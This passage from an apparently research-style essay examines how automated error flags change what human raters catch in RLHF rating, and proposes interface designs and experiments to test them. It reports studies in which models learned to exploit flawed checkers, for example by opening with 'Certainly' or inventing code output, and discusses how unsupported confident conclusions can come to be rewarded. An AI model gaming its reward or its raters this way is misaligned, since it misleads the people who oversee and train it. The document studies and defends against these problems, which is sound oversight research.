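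Suppose a flagger marks 40 of 100 errors and 10 correct passages. Raters trust it and confirm 95% of its correct flags, but they find only 45% of the unflagged errors, for a total of 65. A second flagger marks 85 of the errors but also 200 correct passages. Raters tire of the false flags and confirm only 75% of the correct ones, but they find half of the unflagged errors because they don't assume that unflagged passages are correct. They find about 71 errors in total.

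The second flagger helps raters find six more errors but gives them 190 more false flags to dismiss. The extra work may be worthwhile if the errors are security holes, but not if they are typos. Despite its high precision, the cautious flagger could do harm if raters trusted it too much. If they found only 30% of the unflagged errors, their total would drop to 56, below the 60 they find without flags.

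### When ratings train a model

Raters' average accuracy can rise while the training data get worse. In the first example, with 70% recall, suppose the 70 flagged errors are all wrong facts and the 30 unflagged errors are all bad inferences. Without flags, raters find 60% of each kind. With flags, they find 90% of the wrong facts but only 40% of the bad inferences. The number of errors found rises from 60 to 75, but the ratings penalise bad inferences less.

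A change in how often raters notice faults can reverse what training rewards. Suppose an unsupported but confident conclusion raises an answer's rating by 5 points because it makes the answer sound more useful, but lowers it by 10 points if the rater notices the fault. If raters notice 60% of such conclusions, each one lowers an answer's rating by 1 point on average, so training discourages them. If the share noticed falls to 40%, each one raises the rating by 1 point on average, and training encourages them.

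Random misses are less dangerous because they affect all kinds of error alike. In a simple model by Gupta and Joshi, a checker accepts a share p of wrong answers and rejects a share q of correct ones. The average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers is 1 − p − q times what a perfect checker would give. With p at 40% and q at 10%, the difference is halved, so training still favors correct answers, but less strongly.

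Collecting more ratings improves the estimate of the average rating but does not remove a bias that raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction. Averaging would not remove that shift, and a model trained to predict ratings could learn it. The same statistical argument would apply to a blind spot caused by flags. Checks on agreement would also miss the blind spot, since raters who see the same flags tend to agree more closely.

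*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes "feature-dependent noise", errors that depend on what is being judged, from mistakes that are equally likely on every item. In one example, a judge errs because an important detail is hard to notice. If flags draw raters' attention away from unflagged text, they make some details harder to notice in every answer the raters see.

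Experiments with automatic checkers show how much the pattern of mistakes can matter. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short programs and randomly reversed some of the test results used as its reward. When up to 20% of the results for whole groups of answers were reversed, the model's final score stayed within about one percentage point of its score without reversals, although the uncertainty ranges allow for losses of several points. They say the experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

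Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, did build in blind spots. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and altered the checker in several ways:

- When it made random mistakes, training was slower but ended at a similar level of accuracy.
- When it accepted answers that were nearly right, the models improved and then stalled. After about 50 training steps it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so the models had little reason to become more exact.
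- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word, and their accuracy levelled off too early.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code and make up its output, and almost all their answers became wrong.

The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers, because the models learned to produce those wrong answers. The nearly right answers are the closest parallel to long reports, where a model could learn to write text that would pass a check of its names and dates but fail a check of its reasoning.

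Some blind spots do less damage. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the main question is whether the model can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. In one study they review, faulty tests accepted some wrong programs, but the model didn't learn to produce more of them, and its accuracy on other problems was unaffected. If a flagger overlooks an error that models rarely make and gain nothing from making, the model may never learn to exploit that gap.

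A flagger that shares the trained model's mistakes is a greater concern. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on mathematics fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A standard correction for noisy rewards didn't help, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) had already found that when strong models are trained on weaker models' labels, the structure of the labelling mistakes matters as well as their number.

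All this evidence comes from automatic checkers or synthetic labels, and most of it from arithmetic, mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Human raters notice things that a fixed rule cannot detect, and would probably object if the same oddity began to appear in every answer. They are less likely to object to a gradual increase in plausible but unsupported conclusions, especially if the flagger never marks them.

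## Interface designs that keep raters checking unflagged text, and how to test them

Raters may neglect unflagged text whenever an interface uses flags, or they may neglect it because the usual display shows all the flags before they start reading. If the display is the cause, a developer could change it and keep most of the benefit of flags. Researchers have tried several other displays, but mostly on tasks that didn't require searching unflagged text.

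### Judging before the flags appear

The rater could first mark errors on a page without flags, then see the flags and revise her work. If she searches as hard on the first pass as she would if no flags were coming, she finds as many unflagged errors as she would alone, and the flags help however small a share of the errors they cover.

The most direct evidence comes from radiology. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, describe a 2004 experiment by Zheng and colleagues. When marks appeared with the image, radiologists did worse than without marks, mainly because they found fewer of the unmarked targets. When marks appeared only after the radiologists had interpreted the image once, they had little effect. This suggests that delaying marks reduces their harm, though it may also reduce their benefit.

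In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this order along with other "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI gave suggestions, and a quarter of them were wrong because it had failed to recognise the key ingredient. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

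| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Questions the AI got wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. It did not raise overall accuracy, probably because people also used correct suggestions less. On questions the AI got right, accuracy was about 72% when suggestions appeared immediately and 67% with forcing, according to a rough calculation from these averages.

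The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than the other two. People who decide first can also drop a correct answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. A rating interface could keep the rater's first marks on the page and ask for a reason before she removes one, though requiring a reason would also preserve some of her false reports.

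People found the forcing designs more complex and were slightly less willing to use them, though the difference in willingness could be due to chance. Across all the designs, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least. Forcing helped most among people who enjoy demanding mental work, and this was also the group that clearly liked it less. A developer who asks raters which interface they prefer could therefore pick the one in which they miss the most errors.

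The kind of cognitive forcing also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) covers AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. People overlooked errors least often with a design called "Assumptions" and most often with one called "WhatIf". In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts with the help of suggestions, and partial explanations made them less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. A critique could work in the same way by naming a passage and a type of problem and leaving the rater to work out the rest. But these experiments concern wrong advice, and a rater who misses an unflagged error has received no advice about it.

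A full first pass takes as long as rating without flags, so it loses most of the time that flags save. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest designs only where they are likely to improve the decision. Raters may also skim the first pass because they know that flags are coming. A developer can check for this by comparing these raters' first passes with the work of raters who never see flags.

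### Evidence instead of a verdict

An interface can also give raters material to judge without telling them what to conclude. Jain and colleagues compared several versions of an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict and a confidence score. Separate groups, averaging 72 raters each, saw different parts of this output while judging single sentences from a chatbot's answers. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

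When the AI's own verdict was right, raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 84–86% when the AI was right, but raters were then significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing arguments for two opposite verdicts made no clear difference either way, perhaps because raters ignored them.

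Showing a verdict without reasons or a confidence score did no reliable harm. A bare flag resembles that version. A critique model's comment combines a verdict with reasoning, as the most misleading versions did. The reason attached to a flag gives the rater something to test, but it can also lead her to abandon a correct judgment.

As raters gained practice, evidence alone stopped making a reliable difference to their accuracy. In a later round with the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than they were unaided. A developer would therefore have to retest an interface as its raters improve.

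*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to nine sets of questions, ranging from general knowledge to deceptive behaviour. On the questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, people who saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% unaided. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

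A second method split each question into about nine smaller ones and asked people to answer those the model was unsure of. With this method, the benefit depended less clearly on whether the model was right. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people not seeing the model's answers, but they also describe the method as showing the model's proposed answers on the screen.

Splitting questions into smaller ones raised accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages but lowered it by 42 points on a set of expert-level science questions, though each figure rests on few questions. It did not improve the detection of deception. The model had divided the conversations by topic, such as gardening advice, and none of the smaller questions was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A flagger that checks one claim at a time can likewise leave the overall argument unchecked.

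Sources also seem safer than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations raised people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, whereas clickable sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Evidence can still mislead if it covers only what supports an answer, as the coloured facts did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

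Evidence can keep raters checking unflagged text only if it appears beside every claim. If each sentence of a 40-sentence report has its own quotation, no sentence looks as if it has already passed a check. But a bad inference may have no source that contradicts it, and a rater with 40 quotations to read may check only a few. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) watched five people use a food-science chatbot that listed its evidence in tables and whose workings contained planted errors. The participants read the answer first and then looked for entries that matched it, and one was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information".

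Lee and colleagues then built an interface that summarises the evidence first and reveals the answer only when the user ticks a box to certify that they have reviewed it. Six food scientists used it, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the interface helped them catch more errors. The researchers warn that people learn to click past trivial interruptions, so they made theirs informative. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that also lists facts a summary leaves out, which a mark on a passage can't show. The paper doesn't report a user test of the prototype.

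### Graded shading

On-off flags divide a text into suspect passages and apparently safe ones. Shading each sentence by its estimated chance of being wrong avoids this sharp division, and a rater can divide her time according to those estimates.

Kneusel and Mozer tested this idea on images. In their first experiment, 25 people had 15 seconds to click on all ten 2s in a grid of 100 handwritten digits. A simulated classifier estimated how likely each digit was to be a 2, and likelier digits appeared darker against a pale background. Halfway through, people had found 54% of the 2s with shading from a weak classifier (d′ of 0.75), compared with 49% without shading. The researchers urge caution about this difference because they looked at several measures before finding it.

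People with shading did not fall behind later in the trial, as they might have if they had neglected the pale 2s. But the results combine dark and pale 2s, so they don't show how many pale ones people missed. Kneusel and Mozer report that graded shading helped people more than boxes did across their experiments, which included natural images and a real classifier.

Checking a shaded sentence takes more work than recognising a dark digit, which a reader can do at a glance. Shading also repeats the flagger's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' method gives confident falsehoods the lowest uncertainty scores, so those falsehoods would have the palest shade, and a rater might trust them more than plain text because the scale looks precise.

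The choice of colours could make this worse. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people most liked a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score. People who had rated a faulty answer as accurate trusted the model less once they saw the scores. But the researchers used made-up scores, and liking a design doesn't show that it helps people find errors. A colour for high-scoring phrases is a support highlight, so it openly signals the approval that unmarked text only implies. Shades of a single warning colour, with a faint tint on even the least suspicious sentence, might avoid that signal. Lee and colleagues decided against any overall certainty colour because their system had no reliable score covering every kind of mistake.

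Ranking is another way to grade flags. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lists doubtful passages in order of priority and suggests how to respond to each. Eighteen people who could do only a limited amount of checking worked more efficiently with it than with plain confidence cues. A ranked list could still draw attention away from passages that aren't on it.

In interviews before they built the tool, Mei and colleagues found that readers often doubted how statements fit together. One noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. A flag linking two sentences could show raters such contradictions, whereas shading each sentence separately would not.

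### Telling raters what the flagger misses

If raters trust unflagged text too much, better information might correct this. Zhang and colleagues recommend that designers explain in the interface that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness, and avoid any visual convention implying that someone has verified the unflagged text. For example, a green tick on a page without flags would imply verification.

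General warnings have not worked well. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI's evidence could mislead and that its ratings could be wrong, yet raters still relied too heavily on the fuller versions. But none of these warnings described the kinds of error that the tool tended to miss. The students in the gauge-watching experiment by Dixon and colleagues knew which kind of mistake their aid made and handled its misses well, but this may have been because they received feedback after every trial.

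An interface could give the rater an estimate for the text in front of her:

errors still unflagged ≈ confirmed flags × (1 − R) ÷ R,

where R is the flag recall. If she has confirmed three flags and recall is 60%, about two errors remain. This gives her a reason to keep looking, but she may stop once she has found two. The estimate is also only as good as the recall figure, which can differ between kinds of error and change with each new model.

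Telling raters about the flagger's weak points takes little effort. But raters told to watch for bad inferences may pay less attention to everything else, and raters with no time left can't act on the information.

### A second rater for unflagged text

Some remedies add a check on the text the first rater neglects instead of trying to change her habits. In the earlier example with 70% recall, a rater with flags misses 18 of the 30 unflagged errors. If a second rater finds 60% of those 18, the number of errors found rises from 75 to about 86. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the errors the first rater missed are probably harder to find than average.

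The second rater needs the whole text, because she can't spot a contradiction if she sees only one of the conflicting statements. The interface should show her no flags and shouldn't reveal that the passages she is judging went unflagged, or she may trust them for that reason.

Jain and colleagues found that combining raters' verdicts improved accuracy. The majority verdict of several unaided raters was right on 80.6% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. Among raters who saw evidence, majority voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5% on the sentences the AI was unsure about. These raters all judged the same sentences, so the result doesn't directly test splitting a text between two people.

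In the same study, Jain and colleagues also used human ratings for only the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and accepted the AI's verdict on the other 1,638. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters had evidence. But the published percentages imply that roughly 125 of the accepted verdicts were wrong, so more than half of the AI's mistakes went uncorrected.

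This kind of division scored 69.3% in Xu and colleagues' study, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, but the study was far too small to confirm a 0.4-point gain. On the deception questions, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. A flagger with the same weakness would leave its worst mistakes in the unflagged text.

Having a second person read all the unflagged text roughly doubles the cost of rating. A developer could instead have a careful rater check a random sample of unflagged sentences. If 3.6% of unflagged sentences are wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about 18 errors and give the error rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. The result would show whether the remaining text needs a second rater, though it would not correct the errors there.

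### Seeded errors and feedback

A developer can seed errors into unflagged passages and afterwards show raters which ones they missed. Learning that she found two out of eight gives a rater a more personal reason to slow down than a general warning does. Translators in the study by Zouhar and colleagues accepted fewer flags just after a seeded error, but this shows that they were more cautious about flags, not that they searched the unflagged text better.

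The seeded errors have to resemble the ones the flagger misses. If they are as obvious as the sentence about squirrels, raters will learn to spot nonsense but still miss a faulty inference. Developers could test each seeded error on the flagger and keep the ones it misses, much as McAleese and colleagues did with bugs for CriticGPT.

Raters who were told only about the errors they missed would be encouraged to report everything, so they also need to be told which correct sentences they reported as wrong. The developer can't treat ratings of texts with seeded errors as ratings of the model's own answers, so if one text in ten is seeded, about a tenth of the paid rating time goes to training and monitoring the raters.

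A small number of seeded errors also gives only a rough measure of any one rater. A rater who finds half of all unflagged errors in the long run will usually find between 6 and 14 of 20 seeded ones. Seeding is therefore better for teaching raters, or for measuring a large group, than for deciding quickly whom to dismiss.

### What overall accuracy and agreement hide

To choose between these remedies, developers need to measure separately how many unflagged errors raters find. In the earlier example with 70% recall, raters found 75 of 100 errors whether the flags had made them miss six unflagged errors or none, so developers couldn't detect the loss from the total.

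Agreement between raters can rise as they miss more errors. If two raters each have a 60% chance of finding an unflagged error, independently of each other, they agree (both find it or both miss it) 52% of the time. If flags elsewhere cut each rater's chance of finding it to 20%, they agree 68% of the time.

### The same errors with and without flags elsewhere

To isolate the effect of flags, experimenters can give different raters the same unflagged errors and change only the flags on the rest of the page. Suppose each text has 100 sentences and ten seeded errors. Two of these errors are targets, which are never flagged. The experimenters flag some of the other eight errors and some correct sentences.

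| Condition | Errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Flag recall | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No flags** | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| **Few flags, low recall** | 4 | 4 | 40% | 50% |
| **Many flags, low recall** | 4 | 12 | 40% | 25% |
| **Many flags, high recall** | 8 | 8 | 80% | 50% |

Comparing the flagged conditions with the clean page shows whether flags make raters miss the targets. Comparing the two low-recall conditions shows whether the number of flags matters, and comparing the two conditions with many flags shows whether recall matters. Precision changes in both of these last comparisons, because the number of flags multiplied by precision equals the number of errors multiplied by recall. The condition with few flags and low recall has the same precision as the one with many flags and high recall, so comparing them helps separate the effect of precision from the effects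 of flag number and recall.

Each rater would be randomly assigned to one condition and judge five texts with two targets each. Practice texts should come first, since raters learn how much to rely on a flagger by using it. The targets should include wrong facts, bad inferences and contradictions, some close to a flag and some far from one. A pilot study can show whether raters find about 60% of the targets on a page without flags. If they found nearly all or hardly any, the test could not detect much change.

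The experimenters would record four things:

- the share of targets that raters report
- the share of correct unflagged sentences that they report as wrong
- the time they spend reading unflagged sentences
- how likely they think it is that an unflagged sentence is correct

Experimenters need to count false reports to calculate d′, and the other two measures help distinguish skimming from misplaced trust. Raters who skim may need more time or a second rater, while information and feedback are more likely to help those who trust too much. Experimenters should ask about trust after the last text, or ask a separate group, so the question doesn't make raters suspicious while they work.

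Additional groups of raters could test a remedy on the same texts. The remedy works fully only if they find as many of the unflagged targets as raters who see no flags, and still find more of the flagged errors than those raters do. A remedy that only improves on ordinary flags would be a more modest success.

### How many raters the test needs

Suppose raters find 60% of the targets on a clean page and the experimenters want to detect a fall to 50%. With p₁ and p₂ for these two shares, the number of observations needed in each condition is

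n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

An observation is one rater's chance to find one target. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or about 384 observations per condition.

That figure assumes that the observations are independent, but results from the same rater tend to be correlated because some raters are more careful than others. If each rater has m targets and the correlation between her results is ρ, the experimenters have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten targets per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the requirement to about 730 observations, or 73 raters per condition.

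| Fall to detect | Targets per rater | Observations per condition | Raters per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60% to 50%** | 10 | about 730 | about 73 |
| **60% to 50%** | 40 | about 1,880 | about 47 |
| **60% to 55%** | 10 | about 2,900 | about 290 |

Giving each rater four times as many targets reduces the number of raters needed by only about a third, so recruiting more people is usually better. The four conditions together would need about 292 raters. If each text takes twenty minutes, rating alone would take them nearly 500 hours in total.

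Existing experiments are much smaller. In the study by Tufano and colleagues, the 24 reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments gave developers only about 56 chances to find a seeded error that ChatGPT had missed.

Having each rater work both with and without flags would keep most of the differences between raters from affecting the comparison. About 35 raters could then be enough to compare two conditions, if each were given ten targets with flags and ten without. But habits from the flagged pages could carry over to the unflagged ones. The estimate of 35 also assumes that flags affect everyone equally, and the chest X-ray study suggests that they don't.

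Even the full test could not rule out a small drop in detection. If 73 raters per condition found the targets equally often with and without flags, the 95% confidence interval would still include a drop of about seven points.
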